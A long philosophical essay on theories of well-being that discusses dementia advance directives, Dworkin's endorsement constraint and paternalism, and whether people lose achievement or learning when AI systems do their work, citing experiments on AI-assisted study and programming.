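Dresser's argument about identity is weaker than her argument about information. If Margo were someone else, her daughter would have no special reason to visit her, and what happened to the earlier Margo would be a kind of death, not an illness. The argument about information applies even if Margo is the same person. A woman who dreads dementia because she expects to be miserable bases her instruction on a prediction, and in Margo's case the prediction was wrong. This argument doesn't work if she expected to be happy and hated the thought of being happy in that way.

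Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), questions Dworkin's claim that people in Margo's position can no longer have critical interests of a new kind. She argues that valuing something requires thinking that one would be wrong to stop caring about it, or tying one's self-worth to it. Neither requires a grasp of one's whole life, so a person can lose much of her memory and still value things. One of her examples is a man with Alzheimer's who could no longer have organised a project himself, but who eagerly took part in a psychologist's research because he thought it was important scientific work, and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler.

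### What the carer should do

On Dworkin's view, Margo's carer should in principle withhold the antibiotics. Until she needs them, the carer should take her to the art class and make her sandwiches, since her experiential interests still count and nothing in the document conflicts with them.

On Dresser's view, he should give her the antibiotics, because they are no great burden to her and will let her go on with a life she enjoys. If she were in constant pain that nobody could relieve, the same concern for her present interests could lead him to stop treatment even if she had never signed anything.

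Jaworska thinks he should find out whether Margo still values anything and, if so, help her act on it. If she is proud of her paintings and upset when one goes wrong, they may matter to her in a way the sandwiches don't. He can then do the planning she can't, by buying the paints and getting her to class, and her present values would have a claim to guide her treatment too. If she merely likes the feel of the brush, Jaworska's argument gives him no reason to set the document aside, though Dresser's still does.

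Tiberius's theory also counts against withholding the antibiotics for the sake of Margo's present well-being. On this theory, a person must still care about a value to fulfil it, so if Margo has stopped caring about independence, acting on her old concern for it fulfils no value in her present life. It could only improve her life as a whole, looking back, and the requirement that she still care makes even that doubtful.

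### Does requiring endorsement protect Margo?

If nothing is good for a person unless she endorses it on reflection at the time, nothing is good for Margo any more. Pain presumably remains bad for her, so a carer who accepted this requirement for benefits but not for harms would have a reason to prevent her suffering but, as far as her own good goes, no reason to take her to her art class. He would also have to conclude that dying of pneumonia deprives her of nothing good.

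Relying on what Margo endorsed earlier gives her some protection, though perhaps not of a kind she would now welcome. It prevents other people from remaking the end of her life to suit themselves, but it also lets her younger, healthier self decide that her present happiness doesn't count. It does nothing for people who never had values to record, such as a man whose lifelong impairment kept him from forming any. His interests shouldn't depend on whether his carers have an earlier self to consult.

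Requiring only present engagement protects Margo, the impaired man and Baby. A carer can apply this requirement by noticing what makes Margo smile and what she pushes away. Its weakness is that it ignores the fact that she was an independent woman who would have hated to see herself like this. Many people who love someone with dementia feel that the person's earlier attitudes must matter.

Part of that feeling may be about authority, which is a separate matter from what is good for Margo. A competent patient may refuse antibiotics that would do her good, and her doctors must accept it. Someone could therefore think that antibiotics would be good for Margo but that her carer must withhold them, because she refused them when she was able to. Dresser's point about changing one's mind is still an obstacle to this view, since a competent patient who has refused antibiotics can ask for them at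 any moment.

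## A believer forced to pray: the endorsement constraint and paternalism

Margo's carer has to decide for her because she can no longer judge how her life as a whole should go. Most arguments about paternalism concern people who can still make that judgment. Suppose Ruth believes in God but thinks set prayers are worthless, since God already knows whatever she could tell him. Her government makes everyone attend prayers each evening and fines those who stay away. The officials say they are doing this for Ruth's own good, because a life with prayer in it is a better life. They don't claim that it keeps public order.

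Suppose also that they are right about prayer, so that a neighbour who says the same words and means them has something good in his life. Ronald Dworkin thinks Ruth still gains nothing, because on his endorsement constraint nothing adds to the value of a person's life unless she endorses it. If he is right, there is an argument against making her pray that doesn't depend on doubts about whether prayer is good. Such an argument would suit many liberals, since the major liberal writers have not been sceptics about the good life, as Wilkinson (2003) points out in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*.

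### Dworkin's argument

In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), Dworkin begins by distinguishing what a person merely wants from her critical interests, the kind he thinks Margo's document protects. He wants to sail well, but doesn't think his life would have been worse if he had never cared about sailing. He does think it would have been worse if he had never cared about his children.

Dworkin divides paternalism in the same way. A government that makes people wear seat belts can assume they already want to avoid injury, so it is helping them get what they want. He calls this volitional paternalism. The officials who make Ruth pray are trying to give her a life that is better than she now believes it would be. He calls this critical paternalism, and it is the only kind he argues against.

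The division is less clear than it looks. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994), a critique of Dworkin, discusses a ban on unsafe ski runs. We could call the ban volitional, since skiers presumably don't want to die skiing. But people looking for the best way to live want a good life, so by the same reasoning a ban on immoral ways of living also gives them what they want. Dworkin can answer that Ruth has a considered view about prayer, and that her general wish for a good life doesn't cancel it. This answer works less well for people who have never thought much about how they live.

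The officials might accept that Ruth's attitude matters and still defend what they do. On what Dworkin calls the additive view, good things have value in a person's life whatever she thinks of them, and her endorsement adds to that value. Ruth's evenings would then be worth less than her neighbour's, but still worth something. Dworkin prefers the constitutive view, on which no part of a life contributes to its value unless the person endorses it. He imagines a misanthrope who is loved by many people but thinks their love is worthless. Dworkin thinks this love does not make the man's life much better. He also argues that the additive view can't explain why a good life is good *for* the person who lives it.

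The constitutive view has the same structure as joint necessity, since people can be wrong about their critical interests. But Kagan requires enjoyment, while Dworkin requires the person to think the thing has value. If the songs are good, Testy Tom, who enjoys the Beatles against his will, would meet Kagan's condition but not Dworkin's.

Dworkin supports the constitutive view by describing living well as a skilful performance in response to one's circumstances, an idea he takes from Aristotle. He thinks the value of a performance depends partly on why the person does it, not just on its results. Someone who recites a prayer out of fear of the rack acts for a reason that has nothing to do with God, so she hasn't responded to whatever makes devotion valuable.

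Prayer is a convenient example for this argument because it is doubtful that anyone can pray without meaning it, so Ruth's government may not have put any prayer into her life. Many other goods can be brought about by compulsion. A boy who learns arithmetic only because his teacher makes him still knows arithmetic, and the argument from prayer doesn't show that this knowledge is worth nothing to him.

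### Integrity

The constitutive view also leaves room for some paternalism. Suppose a government bans religious orders because it thinks that religious devotion wastes people's lives. A man who would have become a monk goes into politics instead. He does some good there and sees that it is valuable, though he always believes that the monastery would have been better. On the constitutive view, the good things in his political life can benefit him because he endorses them, so the government could say that it has improved his life.

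Dworkin closes the gap with the idea of ethical integrity, which a person has when he lives in the conviction that his life is the right one for him. Dworkin gives integrity priority over other goods, so a life at odds with someone's deepest convictions can't be better for him than a life at peace with them. As a politician, the man lacks the integrity he would have had as a monk, so the ban has not helped him. Dworkin concludes that critical paternalism defeats itself, because it can't deliver the better lives that are supposed to justify it.

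The political philosopher Will Kymlicka gives a shorter version, which Sládeček (2021) quotes in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*. Kymlicka writes that "No life goes better by being led from the outside" according to values the person doesn't endorse. He also uses the example of prayer, saying that forcing someone to go to church won't improve her life even if she is wrong to think that praying is a waste of time. His target is perfectionism, the view that the state may promote good ways of living as such. He adds that people need to be free to question their values, since they may be mistaken about them. So if Ruth wants to hear the case for prayer, his argument gives her government a reason not to stop anyone from making it.

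### Pressure that people are later glad of

Dworkin accepts some compulsion. Parents who make a child practise the piano may improve her life, because she may come to agree that it was good for her. If she never does, she has lost little. Compulsion can therefore be justified if it is brief, doesn't close off other lives, and has a good chance of winning the person's approval.

The approval must also be genuine, and Dworkin denies that it is if hypnosis, brainwashing or fear produced it. Threats of punishment damage people's ability to think about the merits of what they are being made to do, so he doesn't count even a sincere conversion as a success if a threat brought it about. A government also may not win approval by hiding the alternatives. Dworkin thinks living well means responding to a challenge, and he sees no reason to think people do this better when others have "narrowed, simplified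 and bowdlerized" it in advance.

These conditions matter because force sometimes changes minds. Wilkinson notes that the relation between coercion and belief is complicated, and refers to a biography of Augustine. Augustine had opposed using the law against the Donatists, a rival church in Roman North Africa. He changed his mind partly because his home town, once Donatist, had converted out of fear of the emperor's laws, and its people now seemed thoroughly glad of it. On the constitutive view alone, it is hard to explain why this forced conversion wasn't a success.

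Dworkin can say that fear had corrupted the townspeople's judgement. But *Liberalism and Paternalism* objects that he concedes paternalism can work when people come to endorse it, then sets arbitrary limits on which endorsements count. The law inevitably helps to form people's convictions, and many of those convictions are fairly unreflective to begin with. The piano lessons seem to support this objection. The child practised to keep her pocket money, and Dworkin doesn't think this disqualifies her later gratitude.

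A better test may be the state of the person's judgement now. George Sher, whom Wilkinson cites, holds that later endorsement counts if it responds to reasons, and Sumner also thinks that authentic endorsement can follow indoctrination. Suppose Ruth's government repeals the law after ten years. With nobody threatening her and every alternative open, Ruth finds that she values evening prayer, and she could say what would change her mind. It would be strange to tell her that prayer can't be good for her because of how she came to value it. We can still blame the government for the ten years of fines. But this test gives paternalists more room than Dworkin wanted, since they can hope that coercing other people will have the same result.

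### Grave mistakes and changes of mind

Wilkinson's main objections are to the constraint itself. One is that when people make certain important mistakes, the constraint is either incredible or too narrow to exclude as much paternalism as Dworkin wants. To see how this might work, suppose a man refuses to see his daughter because he falsely believes she robbed his mother, and he would see no value in an evening with her. If the constraint applies to whatever he now rejects, the evening could add nothing to his life, even though he is wrong about the theft.

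Dworkin's defender could say that the constraint protects only the man's basic values. Wilkinson draws here on Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgements, where a basic judgement is one that a person would hold whatever the facts were. The man still values closeness to his children, and he rejects the evening only because of a false story. Limiting the constraint to basic values gives a more sensible answer about him, but it also helps Ruth's officials. She rejects set prayers because she thinks that God already knows what she would say and that nothing else could make praying worthwhile. If that is a theological mistake, the officials can claim that prayer serves her basic values after all. Much paternalism is aimed at people whose choices rest on a false belief.

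The endorsement constraint also seems to have trouble with people who change their minds. Imagine a nun who values convent life for thirty years, leaves at fifty, and believes for the rest of her life that those years were wasted. If what matters is her endorsement at the time, the years were good for her and her later judgement makes no difference, which seems odd on a theory that gives so much weight to people's convictions. If what matters is her later endorsement, she destroyed the value of those years by changing her mind. It also seems wrong to let the latest judgement always decide. Parfit describes poets who become worse judges of their own work as they age, and an old poet's contempt for his best poems hardly shows that writing them did nothing for him. Wilkinson concludes that no interpretation of the constraint yields sensible judgements about such people.

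This objection is less specific to Dworkin than the objection about mistakes. The Channel swimmer who finds her logbook at 60 poses the same problem for Adams and Kagan, and anyone who thinks attitudes matter to well-being has to say when they matter. But Dworkin uses his theory to show that a class of laws can't benefit anyone, so he needs a definite answer.

Wilkinson also denies that integrity supports Dworkin's conclusion. In the ordinary sense, a person compromises her integrity by her own actions, and other people can't directly compromise it for her. If the police carry Ruth into the chapel, her integrity is intact, but it would suffer if she faked a conversion to get a promotion. Dworkin could reply that he defines integrity differently, as a match between a person's life and her convictions, which the police can certainly disturb. He would then need a separate argument that this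 match matters more than anything else in a life, because he couldn't rely on people's admiration for ordinary integrity.

In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin discusses a Jehovah's Witness who has always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds but asks for one when he is about to die. Dworkin thinks the man's right of autonomy requires his doctors to give it to him. But the man is choosing against his critical interests as Dworkin understands them. Someone who cared only about his integrity would have a reason to refuse his request, so the appeal to integrity can favour paternalism.

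### Milder coercion

Perfectionists reply that even if Ruth's government achieves nothing with its fines, a gentler government might do better. In a 1995 essay on Kymlicka, which Sládeček discusses at length, Hurka distinguishes a strong claim, that an activity has no value for a person who doesn't endorse it, from a weak claim, that endorsement makes an activity much more valuable. Hurka thinks Kymlicka is entitled only to the weak claim, although Kymlicka's words suggest the strong one.

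The difference is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose that endorsing a good thing doubles its value for the person, and that endorsing a bad thing does not change its value.

| | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's evening walk, worth 2, which she values | 4 | 4 |
| Prayer, worth 5, which she is forced to take part in | 5 | 0 |
| Prayer, worth 5, which she has come to value | 10 | 10 |
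| A pastime worth nothing, which she values | 0 | 0 |
| A pastime worth −3, which she values | −3 | −3 |

On the weak claim, making Ruth give up her walk for prayer raises her well-being from 4 to 5, so only the strong claim rules out forcing her for her own good. Hurka finds the strong claim absurd. Sládeček illustrates this with Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who were dissatisfied with work that others regard as extraordinary. The example doesn't quite refute Dworkin, who can agree that Kafka's novels are great but deny that writing them made Kafka's life better for him while he thought them failures. Marta's medical discovery raises the same disagreement, and intuitions about Kafka are no firmer.

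The bottom row matters more, because there the strong claim doesn't help Ruth either. Hurka asks us to rank ten activities by value and imagine a law that forbids only the worst, which is positively bad. Someone who moves from an activity worth −3 to one worth nothing is better off, whether or not she endorses the change. The endorsement constraint limits what can benefit a person, but it doesn't imply that everything she endorses is good for her.

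Hurka's example is people who want to ban homosexuality because they consider it evil and not merely less good than the alternative. Sládeček objects that this is the view of a particular group, often held for religious reasons, and that a state should not enforce it. He adds that truly evil choices, such as causing suffering to others, were never legitimate options. Both points seem right. But we can forbid cruelty for the sake of its victims, so the second point doesn't show that a ban could never also benefit the person it restricts. The example does show how little the endorsement constraint protects people from officials who are wrong about what is evil.

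Hurka adds that a law against a worthless activity can do no harm, since it takes away something of no value. Sládeček replies that the person loses the pleasure and is left with resentment. If Ajay's bedtime drink benefits him, this reply is correct, though it relies on the value of pleasure and not on endorsement.

Coercion might also supply the endorsement. Hurka imagines a philosopher who knows he would do better to read philosophy but can't resist the television, so his wife makes him read. He already endorses reading, and she only strengthens a motive that was too weak. Habit can sometimes produce a motive that wasn't there, as teachers hope when they make children read Shakespeare.

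Richard Arneson finds a similar gap in Dworkin's formulation of the constraint, which says that something can't make a person's life better if she thinks it has no value. Many people think an activity has value but have no intention of taking it up. A man who spends his evenings on the couch with a beer may agree that playing the cello is worthwhile. If someone made him learn it, the constraint wouldn't rule out his benefiting, because he already thinks that playing has value. Arneson suggests that without such pressure some people will drift from one set of goals to another and never really affirm any of them.

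Dworkin's appeal to integrity doesn't easily cover this man, who has no deep conviction that he belongs on the couch. Sládeček replies that a person can admire an achievement more than their leisure without approving of those who take the leisure away, and that drifting can be right for a period of someone's life. A woman who settles down to a career and children at 35 needn't think her easy-going twenties were worthless. Sládeček also sees a tension in Arneson's own theory, because Arneson's list of objective goods includes living by values one has autonomously embraced.

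Sládeček answers Hurka differently. He would put up with his wife turning off the television, but not with the police coming to his flat to do it. He explains this by the licence that people give to those close to them and wouldn't give to a government, not by his wife's better knowledge of what is good for him. The state may well know better than she does, for instance if she has read on an internet forum that vaccines are dangerous.

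I suspect most readers will share his reaction to the police. But if the philosopher is better off when his wife turns off the television, he gets the same benefit from his reading when a police officer does it, even if the officer frightens him. Sládeček has given a reason why the state may not do this to people, but has in effect conceded that doing it could improve their lives, a concession the endorsement constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

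### Being better off and having the right to choose

Ruth could therefore object to her government in two ways. She could say that praying does her no good, or that whether she prays is for her to decide. The endorsement constraint supports only the first objection. The table assumes that the constraint is true and shows how one objection can hold when the other does not.

| | Could it make her life better? | Does it override her choice? |
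|---|---|---|
| Fining her if she doesn't pray | Not while she sees no value in prayer | Yes |
| Making her practise the piano as a child | Yes, if she later really values it | Yes, but a child's choices have less authority |
| Making her wear a seat belt | Yes, she already wants to avoid injury | Yes |
| Banning a pastime that is bad for her | Yes, by removing something bad | Yes |
| Enrolling her in a choir that she can easily leave | Yes, if she comes to value it | Hardly |
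| Giving her arguments for prayer | Yes, if they persuade her | No |

Seat belt laws and bans on bad pastimes can be good for Ruth by Dworkin's own standard, so if she objects to them she has to appeal to a right to choose. Conversely, parents may have the authority to take a young child to chapel, but under the endorsement constraint going does not in itself make the child's life better unless she comes to see value in it. On Dworkin's view, the Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood has a right to it even though he is choosing against his critical interests. A doctor who gives it to him respects his choice without claiming that it is good for him.

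The constraint also applies only to what is good in itself. Compulsory vaccination can benefit a person who sees no value in it, because staying alive lets her do the things she does value. For the same reason, most defaults are easy to reconcile with Dworkin's view. An employer who enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out gives them money they can later spend as they like. A default is harder to justify when it is meant to enrich someone's life directly. Defaults work partly because people don't pay attention to them, and on Dworkin's view a good that Ruth has never noticed or thought about does not yet enrich her life.

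Sládeček still allows governments to do quite a lot. They can build running paths before anyone has asked for them, buy serious library books that few people will borrow, and cut the price of opera tickets so that people who have never been can find out whether they like it. Someone who prefers reality television has no complaint, because he can still watch it. People can also approve of public support for things they don't want themselves. Someone who will never visit an old building may still be glad that the state looks after it, and an adult who never goes to the theatre may think that schools are right to teach Shakespeare.

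He applies the same approach to a community that shuns girls who go on to higher education. The state may argue against the tradition, press the community to change, and make sure the girls have other options. It may not punish a young woman who knows those options and still chooses the traditional role. This fits Dworkin's conditions better than it might seem, because if endorsement counts only when nobody has narrowed the options in advance, the girls' acceptance of their role is suspect until someone has widened them.

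### Leaving the theory of well-being to the beneficiaries

All these arguments require a government to take a position on what well-being is, even if only on whether endorsement is necessary for it. Haybron and Tiberius (2015) argue in *Well-Being Policy* that, given widely accepted principles of respect for persons, policies meant to promote well-being may not assume any theory of it, whether subjective or objective. On their view, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, policy should promote whatever its intended beneficiaries see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians.

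They want governments to target people's "personal welfare values", the values people themselves regard as bearing on their well-being, rather than satisfy every preference. Ruth may prefer to spend this evening in front of the television, but if she thinks her life goes well because of her friends and her garden, a town that wants to improve her life should consider providing allotments. Her neighbour values prayer, so a quiet room for it would serve him.

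Haybron and Tiberius's proposal is compatible with objective theories of well-being. Hooker could accept it as a principle about how governments should treat people and still believe that knowledge benefits those who don't care about it. It has an advantage over Dworkin's argument because it could be right even if the endorsement constraint is false. It rests on something closer to the right to choose than to a claim about what can make a life better. Haybron and Tiberius take for granted that some policies of this kind are legitimate, but they think their approach strengthens the case for them.

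A government probably can't avoid theories of well-being altogether. Someone has to decide whether the values of a severely depressed man count as they stand, and what to do for babies and for Felicity, the nihilist, who regards nothing as bearing on her well-being. A town with a fixed budget also has to weigh one resident's pleasure against another's excellence. These decisions are hard to make without some idea of what makes a life go well, though they leave officials much less discretion than a mandate to promote the good life would. Ruth, at least, is safe, because an official's wish to see her at prayers concerns her well-being and not his, so he can't cite it as one of his personal welfare values.

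## Work an AI system does for a person: goods that need the person's own effort

Ruth's officials gave her something she hadn't asked for, but a person can also get exactly what he asked for and still miss part of what he wanted. Suppose Sam has wanted for years to write a program that recognises the birds in his garden by their songs. One evening he describes it to an AI system, and an hour later he has a program that works. Nobody pushed him into this, and he likes the program, so the endorsement constraint doesn't count against it. But he wanted to write the program himself, and the AI system wrote it instead.

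Sam could have wanted to have the program, to have made it, or to be able to make it. These often come together, but someone can have one without another. A friend could give Sam the program, he could write it himself and then lose the only copy in a disk failure, and a professional programmer may be able to write it without ever having done so. The AI system has given Sam the program. Whether he also made it, even in part, depends on what he did during that hour, and whether he could now make another depends on what he learned.

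### What it takes to achieve something

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product needn't be worth much. For a marathon runner, it is reaching the finish line, even though she could have travelled there by bus.

Success by luck doesn't count as competence. If an archer shoots badly and the wind carries the arrow onto the bull's-eye, she has achieved nothing. According to a passage quoted in Epoché Magazine, competence also requires the person to know what she is doing and have the right sort of understanding of the final product. Sam put little effort into his program and couldn't explain how it tells one song from another, so by this definition the program isn't his achievement.

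Bradford's *The Value of Achievements* (2012) argues that what achievements produce, such as a cure for cancer or a work of art, can't explain all of their value. She holds that achievements are also good because they exercise the will, a characteristic human capacity whose exercise is good in itself, and that this is why difficulty matters. Philosophers call this kind of view perfectionist too, but it concerns what is good for people, while the perfectionism that Kymlicka opposes concerns what the state may promote.

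Bradford's account of achievement doesn't require a favouring attitude, so Marta's treatment for the blood disease is an achievement however much she resents it. Achievement in this sense is an objective good of the kind Hooker lists, though Kagan would require Marta to enjoy it for it to add to her well-being. On Raz's view, success has to come through one's own efforts, so it also matters which goal the person took up. If Sam's goal was to write the program, he hasn't succeeded, even though a program matching his description now exists. If his goal was to learn which birds visit his garden, the program is only a means, like a pair of binoculars, and he can still succeed by listening and keeping records.

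A desire theorist can explain Sam's loss more simply, since he wanted to write the program himself. But this explanation doesn't cover his neighbour, who never particularly wanted to do things herself and hands over, one by one, all the tasks that used to challenge her. Bradford can say that the neighbour is missing out on something good. Kagan can say that she herself is worse off only if she used to enjoy those tasks.

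Bradford's view is vulnerable because it emphasizes effort. If difficulty were all that mattered, Sam would achieve more by writing his program on punched cards. Mozart may have composed an opera with less effort than a lesser composer would have needed, but few people would think less of the opera for that. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that the difficulty view focuses too narrowly on the will, and that an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. In *On Being Difficult*, von Kriegstein (2019) objects to Bradford's idea that difficulty is a matter of how much intense effort a person expends.

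The wider view seems better. On the narrow view, any effort an AI system saves a person means some loss of achievement. On the wider view, an AI system could save Sam a great deal of effort with little loss, as long as the work that remains draws on his ear for birdsong, his judgement or his imagination, which he would have to check.

### Directing the system

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, assess achievements by four variables: the value of the output, whether the person played a significant and non-lucky part in causing it, how much effort, time or stress her commitment took, and whether she acted voluntarily. They don't treat such a burden or voluntariness as strictly necessary, since someone forced at gunpoint to run a marathon has still done something impressive. They think automation threatens the first three variables and creates an "achievement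 gap", in which the work gets done but no person can take much credit for it. Their interest in achievement comes from a theory of meaningful work modelled on Wolf's account of meaning, so they too want work to be both worthwhile and something people care about.

Danaher and Nyholm distinguish three ways of working with a machine. A supervisor makes the plan and the machine carries it out. A maintenance worker keeps the machine running, as a road crew supports a touring musician. An order-follower carries out the machine's plan, like a warehouse worker who walks the route an algorithm has chosen. Danaher and Nyholm think supervisors keep more of the goods that need a person's own effort than the other two do.

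Sam supervised the work poorly. Imagine instead that he knows how alike a blackcap and a garden warbler sound. He chooses the recordings, designs a test that includes both birds, and rejects two versions of the program because they confuse the two. This Sam has done something difficult and understood what he was doing. He didn't write the code, but he can claim the part of the work that depended on his knowledge, just as a house is an architect's achievement even though she didn't lay the bricks.

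This comparison is limited, because an architect usually understands how the builders will do what she asks. Danaher and Nyholm discuss AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It extrapolated strategies from earlier games, and some of them surprised its designers. The designers built a remarkable machine, but Danaher and Nyholm deny that the designers were in any meaningful sense responsible for its winning moves. Similarly, if the AI system finds a clever way of separating the two songs that Sam would never have thought of, his careful instructions don't make the idea his.

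### Choosing among drafts

Ines wants to write an essay about the street where she grew up. She asks an AI system for ten drafts and picks the best. Choosing can be skilled work, as it is for a photographer who takes 400 pictures and keeps one. But the photographer also found a spot, waited and took the pictures, whereas Ines chose among drafts she hadn't written, as an editor chooses among submissions.

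We can test how much Ines's choice contributed by asking what would have happened if a stranger had chosen. If the stranger would probably have picked an equally good draft, Ines made little difference. If only someone who had lived on the street could tell that nine of the drafts misrepresented it, her choice depended on what she knew, and the result wasn't luck. Even so, her achievement is choosing a good draft. To claim the essay as her achievement, she would need to be responsible for more of its content, for example by cutting the draft's invented grocer and working out what she wants to say about the real one.

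This makes authorship a matter of degree, which fits the weaker hybrid theories, on which more of an objective good brings a greater benefit. Degrees of authorship are also compatible with joint necessity, because Kagan allows that a person may possess a good more or less fully. Ines possesses her essay less fully than if she had written every sentence, and she benefits less from enjoying it.

### Effort moved to harder work

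Using an AI system for one task may free people to attempt a harder one. A mathematician who used to spend a month checking routine steps in a proof may now spend it on the idea the proof needs. Danaher and Nyholm consider a similar reply, that automation may reduce the commitment required in one place and increase it in another. They answer that the new demands can be arbitrary, and that extra effort doesn't help much if it goes into something less valuable. An Uber driver no longer has to search for customers or plan routes, but may have to drive longer to earn a decent wage.

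This argument is persuasive about the driver, but it depends on where the effort goes. The mathematician puts hers into something more valuable, so she may achieve more than before on all four variables. Automation will almost certainly remove some achievements, but it doesn't follow that people will have fewer overall. Danaher and Nyholm think the good new tasks will go mostly to an elite, but this is a claim about the labour market, and someone could reject it while accepting their account of achievement. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to them, accepts that automation raises serious concerns but finds the talk of gaps much less worrying, because that talk rests on several conceptual ambiguities.

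The mathematician's defence also works only while there is harder work that the system can't do better than she can. If there is none, she must either give up the achievement or do the work by hand when she doesn't have to.

### Difficulty that people keep on purpose

People who play games adopt goals that require their own effort. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts the rule that she must hit it with a club because the rule makes golf possible. Suits thought that people in a utopia with no needs left to meet would spend their time on games. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world whose technology can do everything people now do for practical reasons, and he considers whether people there could still have a purpose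 by adopting goals that require their own effort.

Following work by Hannah Maslen, Julian Savulescu and Carin Hunt on praise, Danaher and Nyholm say that a person can't earn more credit by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way can itself be an achievement. They also suggest hobbies and sports as places to look for achievement when work no longer provides it. These claims are consistent if the person's aim determines whether the difficulty is arbitrary. Someone who has to drain a field gains nothing by digging the ditch with a spoon, but a climber who refuses the helicopter isn't making her task needlessly harder, because she wants to climb the mountain. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) also treats needless difficulty as a problem for Bradford's analysis, and proposes explaining the value of achievement in terms of competition.

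Sam could therefore put the AI system aside and write his program by hand. If he cares about making it, he is like the climber, and a hybrid theorist has no reason to call the difficulty fake, because Sam is still exercising reason and skill. His preference for programming over climbing is an example of what Wall and Sobel call a warrantless attitude, since programming doesn't have to be the better activity to justify it.

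But chosen difficulty can't preserve everything that made Marta's discovery valuable, because part of its value was that patients needed it. Suppose a machine could have found the treatment in an afternoon. If she kept the machine switched off to find the treatment herself, she would be making sick people wait for the sake of her own achievement. If she let the machine go first and then worked out the answer without looking, she would harm nobody, and she might enjoy it and become a better scientist, but her work wouldn't be what cured the patients. On Danaher and Nyholm's account, which gives more credit for more valuable outputs, her achievement would be smaller. Bradford could say that the work was still difficult, but she doesn't deny that a product's value also counts.

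Lee Sedol's retirement in 2019 suggests a second limit. Go was already a game whose players chose its difficulty for its own sake, and he had been world champion 18 times. He told reporters that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Go was as difficult as before, but he seems to have valued being the best, which AlphaGo had made impossible. Someone who values playing well can go on as before, as chess players have for decades, though no human can now beat the best chess programs.

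### Learning with an AI system

Third, Sam might have wanted to be able to write the program. Researchers have run randomised experiments on whether people learn less when an AI system helps them.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested tutors based on the language model GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to PsyPost, the students were in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish school in autumn 2023. They practised mathematics problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam with no help. During practice, one randomly chosen group also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another had a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had no AI. Compared with the group without AI, the group with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems and 17% worse on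 the exam. The group with the protective version did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues also report in the original working paper that students often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them, and didn't think this had reduced their learning. The protective version largely removed the harm, but students who used it were no better at mathematics than those who had no AI. So the design of a tool matters, but a much higher practice score is weak evidence of what a student has learned.

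Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people more like Sam. They paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could produce the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on average (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.010). They finished slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the median programmer ran into three errors without AI and only one with it.

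*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger but very short online experiments. Participants solved a series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The table gives each group's average result without AI. The figures for the programmers come from InfoQ (2026).

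| | People analysed | Practised with AI | Practised without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin: quiz on the library | 52 | 50% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues: fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues: fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The second fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems. Someone with the assistant could pass without knowing any arithmetic, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second, the researchers used a pretest without AI to decide who stayed, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

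Participants could also skip problems, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of giving up. Those who had used AI skipped more in the first experiment (20% against 11%) and in the reading experiment (8% against 1%), but in the second experiment the difference was small and not significant (10% against 7%). Nobody lost money by skipping or answering wrongly, so a person might skip because she saw no point in solving fraction problems when an AI had just been doing them for her. That would be sensible, and it wouldn't show that she had become less persistent with things she cares about.

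AI help does not always damage learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but learning gains didn't differ significantly between the two groups that got hints.

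### Understanding what one has made

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers in their experiment who had the assistant, and sorted them into six groups by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
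| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so people who were already keen to understand Trio may have asked more questions. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, against 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups hadn't differed significantly at the pretest, but they too had chosen what to ask for.

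The quiz also bears on Bradford's second condition, since it covers the ideas behind a program the person has just finished. Someone who scores 39% has a working program but little understanding of why it works, as Sam did. The two people who scored 86% understood their code, but only after the assistant had written it. Their questions made them better able to write such a program, but they did not make that one, just as a student who comes to understand a proof in a textbook has not written the proof.

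We can't tell the three things from the finished program. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output while one has used AI in place of practice and the other alongside it. Only the second may have become more skilled. The study is observational, so it can't show what caused the differences it found.

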